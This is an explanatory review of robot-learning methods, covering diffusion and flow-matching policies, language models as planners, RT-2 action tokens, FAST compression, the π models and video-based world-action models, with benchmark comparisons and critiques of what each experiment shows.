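| Pour sauce onto pizza dough | 0% | 79% |
| Spread the sauce | 0% | 100% |

When someone moved the T-shaped block during a trial, the policy changed its approach and pushed from the other side. An extended version of the paper added tasks with two arms, including folding a shirt, which succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. The baselines on the real arm were weak, so the simulated tasks are a better measure of how much diffusion improved on earlier work.

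Chi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 46.9% in simulation. For each result, they compute (d − b)/b, where b is the best baseline's score and d is the score of the better of two Diffusion Policy networks. An increase from 20% to 46% on a two-arm task therefore counts as a gain of 130%, while an increase from 91% to 100% on an easier task counts as 10%.

The published scores give an average of 46.7%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding, but only if the results from demonstrators of mixed skill are included. Chi and colleagues say they left these out, and without them the average is about 40%. Across all 26 results, the median relative gain is about 29% and the average difference is about 20 percentage points, which is still a large improvement for one paper.

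The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. Diffusion Policy also used different networks, longer action chunks and a different type of motor command from the baselines. The choice of network alone could matter as much as the switch to diffusion. On Tool Hang, a precise assembly task, when the policies received exact object positions, one Diffusion Policy network succeeded 87% of the time, the other 30%, and the best baseline 31%.

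### Flow matching

Later robot policies often use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that image researchers developed around 2022. Pan and colleagues describe the version used in control. Training draws a line from random noise z to a demonstrated action a:

I_t = ta + (1 − t)z

where t runs from 0 to 1. The network b learns to predict the velocity along this line, a − z, from the current point I_t, the time t and the observation. To generate an action, the software starts at a random z and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 in a few steps. Pan and colleagues used nine, because more steps brought no further improvement.

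The obstacle example shows why one step isn't enough. At t = 0, the network receives only z, and the average demonstrated action is 0, so the best prediction of the velocity is 0 − z. A single full step gives z + (0 − z) = 0, and the robot hits the obstacle. With several steps, the network can correct the velocity as the action moves closer to one side.

π0, a vision-language-action model from 2024, uses flow matching to generate its actions. Pan and colleagues trained it further on LIBERO, once with flow matching and once with ordinary regression. On three of the four sets of tasks, the better regression version scored within about 2 percentage points of flow matching, and on one of these it scored higher. But π0's earlier training had already used flow matching, so this test can't show whether regression would have worked as well from the start.

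### Do the policies really learn several options?

Chi and colleagues described the ability to keep several options separate as a main advantage of Diffusion Policy. In simulated Push-T, they found that the policy was equally likely to go around the block on the left or the right. In Pan and colleagues' later test, the flow policy always went to the same side.

Longer training may explain the different observations. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that a standard Diffusion Policy increasingly settles on one or a few of the demonstrated options as training continues. In Push-T, it chose the less common side in only 2.4% of attempts. Changing how training assigns noise to actions raised this to 35%, but the success rate stayed about the same on simulated tasks with two options. On two tasks with four options, it fell from 100% to 93% and from 87% to 73%.

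Pan and colleagues also tried to remove the variation from the demonstrations. They ran a trained flow policy without random noise, so that it always gave the same action for the same observation, and used its behavior as new training data:

| Training data | Flow policy | Regression policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 78% | 58% |
| Repeatable demonstrations | 72% | 64% |

The flow policy still did better, so the ability to represent several options can't explain the whole advantage. But the gap shrank from 20 to 8 percentage points, so differences among the human demonstrations may account for much of the original gap.

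Their two-pass policy, which predicts an action and then refines it, suggests where some of the remaining advantage comes from. Its training loss has one term for each pass, with noise z only in the second:

‖π(o, 0, 0) − a‖² + ‖π(o, 0.9a + 0.1z, 0.9) − a‖²

When Pan and colleagues kept the noise but removed the second pass, the policy did about as well as regression. When they kept the second pass but removed the noise, it did worse than regression. A likely reason is that without noise, the second pass trained only on perfect actions multiplied by 0.9, so it was never trained to correct a mistake. The policy did as well as flow matching only when it had both the noise and the second pass.

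Pan and colleagues also measured how the policies act when a small disturbance takes the robot into an unfamiliar state. The flow and two-pass policies tended to choose actions closer to combinations of what the expert did in nearby states. This may matter most in precise tasks, where an error in one direction is harmless but an equally large error in another makes a part miss its slot. They don't know why repeated correction has this effect. Regression sometimes did better with a small or simple network.

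A policy may still need more than one option at some moments. *MARS Policy* (2026) argues that this need varies during a task, and uses a generative policy at ambiguous points and a faster, deterministic one elsewhere. In the obstacle example, the robot has to choose a side only once, and a regression policy could steer it after that.

### Could a lookup table do the same?

Diffusion policies often have over 100 million parameters but learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed that these policies memorize the demonstrated motions and replay the one that best fits the current image.

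They trained Diffusion Policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. For each motion the policy produced, they computed a similarity score

S = 1 − d/D

where d is the distance to the nearest demonstrated motion, and D is the distance between that demonstration and the next nearest one. A score of 1 means an exact replay, while a motion halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5.

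The scores were close to 1 even for unfamiliar images. When the cup stood between the training positions, the policy nearly repeated the motion for one of the four neighboring positions instead of blending the four motions. It also replayed a demonstration when the researchers replaced the view from one camera with a picture of a cat or a dog.

He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. A small network converts the camera images into a list of numbers, and the software finds the training image with the most similar list and returns the motion stored with it. At the 30 training positions, both this table and Diffusion Policy grasped the cup every time, while a simpler table that compared raw pixels succeeded in 63.3% of trials. The first table used 45.5 megabytes of memory and responded in 0.009 seconds, compared with 5.3 gigabytes and 2.65 seconds for Diffusion Policy. A faster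 version of diffusion would narrow the speed gap, since Chi and colleagues had reported a response time of 0.1 seconds. The table can also detect an unfamiliar image and stop the robot, whereas Diffusion Policy produced a motion even for the cat image.

These success rates come from one task and from cup positions that were in the training data, so they don't show that replaying motions would work when a task requires a new motion. In a simulated pushing task from *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, copying the nearest of 2,000 demonstrations succeeded at most 4% of the time, while regression succeeded at least 87% of the time. A better way to compare observations might help the lookup table, but a block that slips as the robot pushes it can end up in more positions than any set of demonstrations covers.

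A policy that memorizes its demonstrations can still produce new motions if it observes its surroundings again after every few actions, because it can replay part of one demonstration and then part of another. With much more data, the policy may also stop memorizing. He et al. trained a large diffusion model to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 examples, it reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it learned the whole outline. They think robot policies could change in the same way but had not yet done so in 2025.

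### Genima: reusing a trained image generator

Diffuser and Diffusion Policy were method transfers, and in its main experiments Diffusion Policy even learned to process camera images from scratch. Chi and colleagues also tried starting from networks pretrained to recognize or represent images. In one simulated task, the best pretrained network reached a 98% success rate, compared with 94% for the best network without pretraining. On the real T-shaped block, two other pretrained networks lowered the success rate from 95% to 80% and 15%.

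Shridhar, Lo and James (2024), in *Generative Image as Action Models*, tested a weight transfer instead. They started from a fast version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and trained it further to draw where a robot's joints should go. Their system, Genima, works in two stages:

1. The image generator receives four camera views and a written instruction. It redraws the views with colored spheres where the base, elbow, wrist and gripper should be 20 time steps later. Stripes on the spheres show how far each joint has turned.
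2. A separate controller reads the spheres and outputs the next 20 joint positions. During training, it sees the spheres on random backgrounds, so it learns to ignore the rest of the picture.

The image generator therefore decides what to do, and the controller works out how to move there. When Shridhar and colleagues removed the stripes, performance fell by half. They trained each system on 25 simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task:

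| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| Genima | 49.6% |
| ACT, a policy that predicts action chunks | 39.6% |
| SuSIE, which generates an image of the next goal | 21.8% |
| Diffusion Policy | 2.9% |
| 3D Diffuser Actor, which also uses depth cameras and a motion planner | 73.8% |

Diffusion Policy did poorly when a single network was trained on all 25 tasks, although it reached a 75% success rate when trained only to take the lid off a pan. Genima used a version of ACT as its controller, and adding the image generator raised the success rate by 10 percentage points over ACT alone. Genima also coped much better with new colors, lighting, table textures and distracting objects, because the image generator tended to redraw the scene with the colors and textures from training. Both systems failed when the researchers moved the cameras.

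This robustness is consistent with the idea that knowledge from internet pictures carried over, and a larger image generator also performed better. But Genima and ACT differ in model size, in how they represent actions, and in pretraining. ACT's image network was also pretrained, though on a recognition task. As with the Wikipedia experiment, the gain alone doesn't show that knowledge from pretraining carried over. A more direct test would train Genima's image generator from random parameters on the same demonstrations.

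SuSIE also uses a pretrained image generator, so its low score shows that having one doesn't automatically help. SuSIE has to draw the future scene accurately enough for a controller to infer the motion, including details that don't affect what the robot should do, while Genima only has to put a few spheres in the right places.

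## 2022 to 2025: language models and action tokens in robots

Genima used a pretrained image generator to plan where the arm should go and left the movement to a separate controller. Researchers at Google had divided the work similarly in 2022, with a language model as the planner. By 2023 they had instead trained a single vision-language model to output motor commands directly, as tokens like the ones it used for words. This helped robots handle unfamiliar objects and instructions, but the model was slow, and training it on robot data could damage the knowledge that made it useful.

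### Language models as planners

If someone tells a language model "I spilled my drink, can you help?", it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which doesn't help a robot that has none. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, introduced SayCan, which restricts the model to a list of skills the robot already has. For each skill, SayCan computes

p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ)

The first factor is the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description ℓ as the next step for instruction i. The second is the estimated chance that the robot will complete the skill (c) from its current state s. Here is the calculation for the spilled drink when no sponge is in view, with invented numbers:

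| Skill | Language model's rating | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The robot looks for a sponge. The software then adds this step to the prompt and repeats the calculation until "done" gets the highest score.

The language model, PaLM, needed no further training, so its use as a planner was a direct transfer. Ahn and colleagues used ordinary robot learning for the movements, training the skills by behavior cloning and estimating their chances of success with reinforcement learning. They tested 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen. SayCan chose a correct series of skills for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. In the real kitchen, these figures fell to 81% and 60%. Without the estimated chances of success, only 67% of the plans were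 correct. The gap was largest for newly added drawer skills, where SayCan planned all 21 tasks correctly but the robot completed only a third.

Ahn and colleagues also replaced PaLM with FLAN, an older and smaller language model. The rate of correct plans fell to 70% and the rate of completed tasks to 61%. The robot and its skills were the same in both tests, so PaLM alone had raised the completion rate by 13 percentage points, though a better planner could not have helped much with the drawers. They described the gain as the first time that an improvement in language models had translated into a similar improvement in robotics.

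In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model more detailed control of a robot. They put a few commands and matching programs into the prompt of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Codex then wrote programs for new commands, using functions that find objects and move the robot. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", it wrote a loop that keeps the robot moving until the object detector reports an apple. When asked to do the same with a banana, but faster and to the left, it changed the velocity from 0.1 to −0.2. SayCan would have needed a separate skill for this.

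On a simulated table with blocks and bowls, Liang and colleagues compared these programs with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations. For tasks that required precise placement, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time when the tasks were familiar, and the programs succeeded 89% of the time. When both the tasks and the objects or positions were unfamiliar, CLIPort almost always failed, while the programs succeeded 62% of the time. The researchers also demonstrated the method on real robots but did not measure success rates there.

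The programs could detect and do only what the supplied functions allowed. For example, no function could detect whether a path was "bumpy", and grasping an object was a single ready-made command. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still described the connection to the physical world as the central bottleneck for this approach, because code consists of discrete symbols while movement is continuous and uncertain.

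### RT-1 and RT-2

A language model can control movement more directly if its tokens stand for motor commands. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *RT-1*, had trained a transformer to control a mobile robot with commands rounded to a fixed set of values. Its successor, RT-2, used the same kind of rounding for commands made up of eight numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for how far it opens, and one for whether to stop. For every number except the last, the software divides the range from a_min to a_max into 256 equal bins:

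bin = ⌊256 × (a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min)⌋

If the gripper can move up to 10 cm in either direction per command, each bin covers about 0.8 mm, and a forward move of 3 cm falls in bin 166. RT-1 had only 35 million parameters and, according to *MissionGPT* (2024), issued three commands a second.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained two much larger vision-language models to produce these eight numbers. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, but PaLM-E did not, so the team reused its 256 rarest tokens to represent the numbers. A training example consists of a picture, a question such as what action the robot should take to pick up a can, and an answer written as a row of numbers. Training the model to predict the next token of that answer is behavior cloning. Gato had also put words and motor commands into one sequence, but RT-2 started from models already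 trained on web data.

The robot data came from 13 robots that Google had operated in an office kitchen for 17 months. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023) gives the total as about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 tasks. The team mixed these with the models' original web data, and between half and two-thirds of the training examples came from robots. The main versions of RT-2 had 5, 12 and 55 billion parameters. The largest was too big for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data center and sent one to three commands a second over the network. The 5-billion-parameter version sent about five commands a second.

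| Test | RT-1 | RT-2, 12 billion | RT-2, 55 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 93% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Symbols, reasoning and recognizing people | 17% | 40% | 60% |

Pretraining made no difference on familiar tasks, but it roughly doubled success with unfamiliar objects and surroundings. The instructions in the last row include pushing a can onto a picture of a heart and moving a banana to the sum of two plus one. The robot demonstrations contained no such symbols or sums, so these instructions provide a test that the Wikipedia experiment lacked. A policy built on VC-1, an image network pretrained for robotics, succeeded on only 11% of its attempts at them.

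RT-1 was also more than a thousand times smaller than the largest RT-2. To separate the effects of size and pretraining, Brohan and colleagues trained the PaLI-X versions in different ways and tested them on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms:

| Training | 5 billion | 55 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from random parameters | 9% | not tested |
| Pretrained, then robot data only | 42% | 52% |
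| Pretrained, then robot and web data | 44% | 63% |

The increase from 9% to 42% probably overstates how much knowledge carried over. Without pretraining, the 5-billion-parameter network did much worse than the tiny RT-1, so it may have been too large to learn well from the robot data alone. With pretraining, it was only modestly better than RT-1, which scored 32%. The symbol tests are more convincing evidence of transfer, because a robot can't place a can on the right picture without recognizing the picture.

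RT-2 did not learn new movements from the web. Brohan and colleagues had expected only concepts to carry over. RT-2 performed poorly at wiping with a towel, folding, and grasping an object by a particular part. In another test, it found the right pen and pushed it, but the pen rolled off the table.

The team also trained a version of RT-2 for a few hundred steps to write a short plan before each command. When asked for a drink, it output a plan to pick up a can of 7up, followed by the numbers for the first movement. A single network now did the work of both SayCan's planner and the robot's policy, though the team gave examples without success rates. RT-2 appeared four months after PaLM-E, so a weight transfer can follow quickly when one company has both a new model and a large collection of robot data.

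### Why more commands a second made learning harder

RT-2 issues a few commands a second, which is enough to pick up a can but not to fold a shirt. At 50 commands a second, with seven numbers per command, binning produces 350 tokens a second, and a language model normally generates tokens one at a time.

The model also learns very little from these tokens. Suppose they record the gripper's position within a range of one meter, so each of the 256 bins is about 4 mm wide. If the gripper moves at 10 cm a second and the robot records five positions a second, each position is about five bins from the last. At 50 positions a second, each is about half a bin from the last, so a model can predict about half the tokens correctly by copying the previous value, without learning where the gripper should go.

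Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed this in *FAST* with a small experiment. They trained a transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points, using binned values. As they raised the number of values per curve from 25 to 800, keeping the curves the same, the error grew steeply, until the model just repeated the first value. The problem also affected real robots. OpenVLA, an openly available model that used the same binning as RT-2, worked well on recordings with few commands a second but struggled on DROID, a varied collection recorded at 15 commands a second.

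### FAST

Pertsch and colleagues removed the repetition by compressing the commands before training. Their method, FAST, works on one second of movement at a time:

1. It rescales each dimension so that most values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG uses to compress pictures. This describes a curve as a sum of waves, starting with the slowest.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds it to a whole number. Small, fast waves become zero.
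4. It puts the numbers in one row, with the slowest waves of all the dimensions first.
5. It shortens the row with byte-pair encoding, a text-compression method that language models use to build tokens from common groups of letters. Here, a frequent combination of numbers, such as a run of zeros, becomes one token.

With its usual scaling, the transform of H values a₀, …, a_{H−1} is

c_k = w_k × Σ a_t cos(πk(2t + 1) / 2H)

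where the sum runs over all time steps t, and w_k is √(1/H) for k = 0 and √(2/H) otherwise. For the steady movement 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, it gives 0.80, −0.45, 0.00, −0.03. Multiplying by 10 and rounding leaves 8, −4, 0, 0. The first number describes the average position and the second the overall direction. Reversing the steps gives 0.14, 0.29, 0.51, 0.66, which is close to the original. A longer smooth movement also leaves mostly zeros, so the number of tokens depends much more on the shape of the movement than on how often the robot records it:

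| Recordings | Dimensions | Commands a second | Tokens with binning | Tokens with FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeV2 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| DROID | 7 | 15 | 105 | 29 |
| Clearing a table | 7 | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Folding shirts with two arms | 14 | 50 | 700 | 53 |

Policies trained with binning made no progress on clearing the table or folding shirts, but the same network learned both tasks with FAST. FAST also made OpenVLA better at folding shirts, so the benefit was not limited to one model. A policy trained on DROID with FAST could follow written instructions in places it had never seen, on three university campuses. Earlier work with DROID had always trained or adapted the policy for the place where it was tested. The new policy could pick up objects and open cupboards, though it was far from reliable.

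FAST changed only how the network represented movements. The pretraining and robot data stayed the same, yet some tasks went from impossible to feasible. A forecaster who had seen binning fail on these tasks could easily have concluded that language models were unsuited to fast, precise movement.

Generating the tokens for one second of movement still took about 0.75 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for a similar policy that used flow matching. *FASTer* (2025) later tried to reduce the delay by learning a more compact set of tokens and generating them in blocks.

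### The π models

The faster policy was *π0* (2024), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its vision-language model, PaliGemma, has about 3 billion parameters and processes the camera images and the instruction. A second network of 300 million parameters, called the action expert, uses PaliGemma's internal results to generate a chunk of movements by flow matching. Only the action expert has to run repeatedly, so π0 could update its commands about ten times a second.

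π0-FAST, the version with FAST tokens, had no action expert. Pertsch and colleagues trained it on the same 10,000 hours of robot data as π0, and it performed about as well, including at folding laundry, after a fifth of the computing time. It also followed instructions more closely on DROID, where π0 often ignored them. Tokens were therefore better for learning, although flow matching was better for running the robot.

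The next model, *π0.5* (2025), first learned to predict FAST tokens and then received an action expert in a second phase of training. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that π0.5's training also included ordinary picture data, such as questions about images. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 turns a broad instruction like "clean the bedroom" into a smaller one like "pick up the pillow" before it moves. SayCan needed a separate language model for this step.

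### When robot training damages a language model

π0's habit of ignoring instructions came from how the team had joined its two parts. The action expert starts with random parameters, so at first its errors are large and say little about the task. Training normally passes these errors back into the vision-language model and adjusts its parameters as well. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that this slowed learning and made the robot worse at following instructions. When they told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

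Freezing the vision-language model would protect its knowledge, but its pretraining included no robot data. With the model frozen, the policy scored 0% at folding shirts and at putting objects in a drawer. Control therefore requires changing the model's parameters, but apparently those changes should not come from an untrained action expert.

The method in Driess and colleagues, knowledge insulation, trains both parts at once with separate signals. The vision-language model learns to predict FAST tokens and continues to train on ordinary pictures and text. The action expert learns the movements by flow matching. In the earlier notation for flow matching, the combined loss is

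−Σ log p(next token) + ‖f(I_t, t, sg(h)) − (a − z)‖²

Here f is the action expert and h is the internal results it reads from the vision-language model. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", leaves h unchanged but makes the training procedure treat it as a constant, so the second term changes only the action expert. When the robot runs, it uses the action expert and doesn't generate the tokens.

The new model learned to clear a table as quickly as π0-FAST, while π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well. The new model also finished the task in half the time π0-FAST took. Continuing to train on pictures and text was especially important when the robot had to put objects it had never seen into a drawer. With that extra data, even a model without the stop-gradient step followed instructions fairly well on some tasks, so the data and the stop-gradient step have partly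 the same effect.

The advantage was smaller on public tests. On DROID, the method scored 0.55, π0 scored 0.49 and π0-FAST scored 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. On a set of long simulated tasks, it reached 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for a newer version of OpenVLA. Driess and colleagues of Physical Intelligence say that the robot still ignores some instructions, probably because its training data lets it guess the task from the scene. Stulp and colleagues report that the company used knowledge insulation again in π0.6.

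RT-2 had already shown signs of this problem in 2023, when its 55-billion-parameter version did better if its robot training also included web data. SIMA 2 later lost some of Gemini's skill in mathematics and science even though its training included such data. Further training can therefore make it hard to see how much a pretrained model could contribute to control, and a better training method may improve a robot without a better model or more robot data.

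### How much does pretraining help?

RT-2's comparisons mixed the effects of pretraining, size and training data. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, provide a cleaner test. They trained the same policy twice on the same simulated tasks, once from random parameters and once from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters:

| Tasks | Random parameters | Pretrained |
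|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, long tasks with one arm | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| SimplerBridge, a simulated copy of a real robot | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| RoboCasa, household tasks with a humanoid | 20.3% | 49.5% |

Pretraining added 26 to 29 percentage points, or 22 to 23 when Lin and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate the actions. These are large effects, but it is unclear from this test how much of them came from knowledge about objects and instructions. The networks that began with random parameters also had to learn vision from robot data alone. Lin and colleagues also did not test a network pretrained on meaningless data, although such pretraining had accounted for the apparent benefit of Wikipedia.

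They also tried to improve the vision-language model for robotics before training the policy. Training it further to answer questions about plans raised success on LIBERO-10 by 2.8 points but lowered it on SimplerBridge by 8 points. Updating all of the model's parameters in this step gave worse results than training a small set of added ones, which again suggests that it is easy to damage something useful in the original model.

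In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better vision-language model makes a better robot policy. They turned nine of these models into policies by the same method, adding less than 1% new parameters, and tested them in three simulators. All the models benefited from pretraining, but their scores on general tests poorly predicted how well they controlled the robot. For example, the older Kosmos-2 beat the more capable Qwen2.5-VL in some environments.

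This seems to conflict with SayCan, where a better language model made a better robot, and with RT-2, where the larger model did better on unfamiliar objects. The difference may be in the tasks. SayCan's language model had to infer what a person wanted, and RT-2 had to recognize things missing from its robot data. Most of the simulated tasks come with plenty of demonstrations and simple instructions, so more general knowledge helps less. A forecaster can expect better general models to help robots understand requests sooner than they help robots handle objects.

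In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the part of the model that processes images mattered most. Policies did much worse when the team kept that part's parameters fixed during training, while keeping the language part fixed mattered less. Training the image part on robot movements beforehand improved the results, even when the team then kept it fixed while training the policy.

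## 2023 to 2026: video generators as simulators and robot policies

The vision-language models behind RT-2 and π0 learned mostly from still pictures and text, which contain little about how objects move. A video generator has to learn more about motion, because a convincing video of someone opening a drawer must show the drawer sliding out as the hand pulls. In 2023 researchers proposed controlling a robot by generating a video of the task and then working out the motions that would produce it. This approach remained minor until 2026, when it became one of the two main ways to build general robot policies. By then, researchers were also using video generators as simulators to train agents and test policies.

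### UniPi: a video as a plan

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, introduced a system called UniPi. Unlike Diffuser, which Yilun Du had also worked on, UniPi generates its plan as a video and infers the actions afterwards:

x₁, …, x_H ~ ρ(x₁, …, x_H | x₀, c)

a₀, …, a_{H−1} ~ π(a₀, …, a_{H−1} | x₀, …, x_H, c)

Here x₀ is the current camera image, c is a written instruction, ρ is a video diffusion model and π is a small inverse dynamics model, like the one that labeled Minecraft videos for VPT. If the instruction is to put the red block in the bowl, ρ generates frames of the arm doing this, and π infers the joint motions that lead from each frame to the next. Only π has to be trained on recordings with motor commands, and those recordings don't have to show the arm performing a task well.

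The generated video has to begin with the real scene and stay consistent with it. Diffuser had fixed the first state during sampling, but when Du and colleagues tried this with video, later frames drifted from the real scene. They instead trained the video model with the current image as an input, which raised success at placing blocks in simulation from 13% to 52%, and further changes raised it to 59%.

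Given instructions that were not in its training data, UniPi put blocks in the right place 60% of the time and in the right position relative to another block 46% of the time. The best of four other policies succeeded 13% and 10% of the time. One of the four generated actions directly with diffusion. Diffusion Policy did this successfully on other tasks the same year, so that baseline was probably weak, and the gap may overstate the value of generating video.

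Du and colleagues also tested whether internet video helped. They pretrained the model on 14 million captioned videos and hundreds of millions of captioned images, then trained it further on about 5,800 robot videos. A classifier used the last frame of each generated video to determine whether the task was complete. It classified 77.1% of the videos as successful, compared with 72.6% without the pretraining. Pretraining therefore improved the videos slightly, but no robot carried out these plans, so the test didn't show whether it improved control.

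### Why the idea took three years to catch on

UniPi, the first attempt at this transfer, came within months of Imagen Video, the 2022 Google text-to-video system whose architecture it used. Competitive results on real robots took until early 2026. The delay was probably due to the lack of good open video models, the cost of training one, slow generation and the success of vision-language-action models (VLAs).

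Most robotics labs could not start from a trained video generator in 2023. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced SuSIE, had to train its own video models to compare SuSIE with UniPi. SuSIE itself could use an existing image editor. In NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review from June 2026, Moritz Reuss roughly estimates that UniPi's video training took 1.7 × 10²³ calculations, or about 156,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. By the same method, he estimates that adapting an open video model for DreamZero, a robot policy from 2026, took about 8,400 hours.

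The quality of the video also limits what the robot can do. In an informal test, NVIDIA gave Google's Veo 3.1 a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. In the video, the arm moved smoothly toward both objects in the right order. But it didn't push the lever all the way down, and its two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, whose motion an inverse dynamics model can't translate into actions for the real robot.

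Slow generation was also a serious obstacle. UniPi could take a minute to generate a realistic video, and in its experiments the robot carried out the whole plan without using new observations. DreamZero first needed 5.7 seconds to compute each 1.6 seconds of movement. Fewer denoising steps, better software and two of NVIDIA's newest chips cut this to 0.15 seconds. Since one project made such a large improvement, slow generation alone probably wouldn't have held the field back for three years.

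Vision-language-action models (VLAs) already worked, and they were cheaper to train and faster to run than video-based policies. Reuss thinks that most teams have the resources to pursue only one approach seriously, and that interest in video grew as VLAs performed poorly at connecting instructions to unfamiliar motions. This account is plausible but rests on one researcher's reading of the field.

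The release of open models seems to best explain the timing. Most of the systems described below start from Wan, a family of video generators that Alibaba released in 2025, and DreamZero appeared about a year later. Robotics researchers had planned motions with predicted video since 2017, and UniPi had specified both the kind of generative model and its use in control. A reader of this work in 2023 could have anticipated the transfer, but its date depended largely on when a company released a good enough video model.

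### Generating the video first, together with the actions, or not at all

World-action models (WAMs), which learn to predict both observations and actions, differ in how they use video. LingBot-VA, from the Chinese company Ant Group, predicts video and then infers actions, as UniPi does. It generates a short stretch at a time and takes in new camera images as it goes. According to NVIDIA's review, LingBot-VA's developers started from a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan and trained it further on 16,000 hours of robot recordings.

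*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter network that predicts video and actions together. Its training started from the video generator Wan. DreamZero combines the future frames and actions into one array and applies flow matching to all of it, given the recent camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. After the robot carries out each chunk of actions, the software replaces the generated frames with real ones, so errors in the video don't build up from one chunk to the next.

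Ye and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed robot. They trained two VLAs on the same data, including versions that had already learned from thousands of hours of other robot recordings. All tests took place in new surroundings with new objects, and the scores give credit for partly completed tasks:

| Tasks | Best VLA | DreamZero |
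|---|---|---|
| Familiar, such as folding a shirt | 27.4% | 62.2% |
| Unfamiliar, such as untying a shoelace | 16.3% | 39.5% |

Most of DreamZero's failures came from errors in the generated video, which the robot then followed faithfully. After the same shortened training, a version with 5 billion parameters scored 21% on easy tasks, while the 14-billion version scored 50%. DreamZero could also learn from video without motor commands. After training on 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks, its average score on them rose from 38% to 54%, though with standard errors of 8 and 10 points, the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

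DreamZero has had mixed results in outside tests. In April 2026, it had a rating of 1750 on RoboArena, a public benchmark that uses real robots at several sites, while the leading VLA, π0.5, had 1622. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, DreamZero succeeded 25.7% of the time and π0.5 28.0%. Dao, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) also report in *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* that DreamZero is much slower, taking 3 seconds per prediction on an H100, while π0.5 takes 0.065 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

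Fast-WAM avoids most of this delay. It learns to predict video during training, but when the robot runs, it uses only the video model's internal features and generates no video. On standard simulated tasks, it performs nearly as well as LingBot-VA without LingBot-VA's 16,000 hours of robot training. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning to predict video, and that generating video while the robot runs may be unnecessary.

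Dao and colleagues extended this by training a small VLA to match the internal features of a larger model. The small model's success rate on LIBERO rose from 95.3% to 97.9%, with no loss of speed. Their main source of features was the vision-language part of NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 world model, which does not generate video, so this result alone is little evidence about video prediction. But they report that the gain persisted when they used features from Fast-WAM.

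*Action Images* (2026) also removes the separate action component, but it does so by drawing the robot's motions as images, as Genima does, so the video model can generate them directly. The method can plan motions, but a version that corrects itself as the robot moves is not yet fully developed.

### What robot video adds

These systems differ in their video models, data and training, so their scores don't show which design is best. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built one model that can generate video and actions in different orders. (An unrelated project, *OpenWAM* (2026), has the same name.) On LIBERO, the model succeeded 98.6% of the time when it generated the video first, 97.6% when it generated both together, and 96.8% when it generated the actions first. A version that predicted both without letting either prediction influence the other reached 98.0%. The order hardly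 matters on these tasks, although they may be too easy to show a difference.

The starting point mattered much more. Yu and colleagues trained the same policy from two versions of the Wan model and tested it on LIBERO-Long, a set of longer tasks. The policy succeeded 68.4% of the time when it started from the original Wan and 97.8% of the time when it started from a version trained further on video of robots and people handling objects.

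The second version also generated frames in a different order. The original Wan processes all the frames of a video together, so early frames can depend on later ones. Yu and colleagues changed the model so that each short chunk of video depends only on itself and what came before it, which they call causal adaptation. They did not measure the two changes separately, so the gain of 29.4 percentage points is the combined effect of both. The additional training used 14,640 hours of video, about half of it synthetic, and took 14 days on 32 NVIDIA B200 chips.

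*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) gives some evidence that video training helps even without a change of architecture. Training the video model on footage of the target tasks before it learned actions raised success on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark, by 19.67 points. Both experiments show that a good general video generator can still be poorly prepared for robot control. Because both started from Wan, they don't measure how much Wan's original training on general video contributed.

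### How action training damages a video model

Near-perfect scores on LIBERO can also hide a failure to generalize. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Video Prediction Policy 2*, compared policies on the standard tasks and on LIBERO-OOD, which combines the familiar objects, layouts and goals in new ways:

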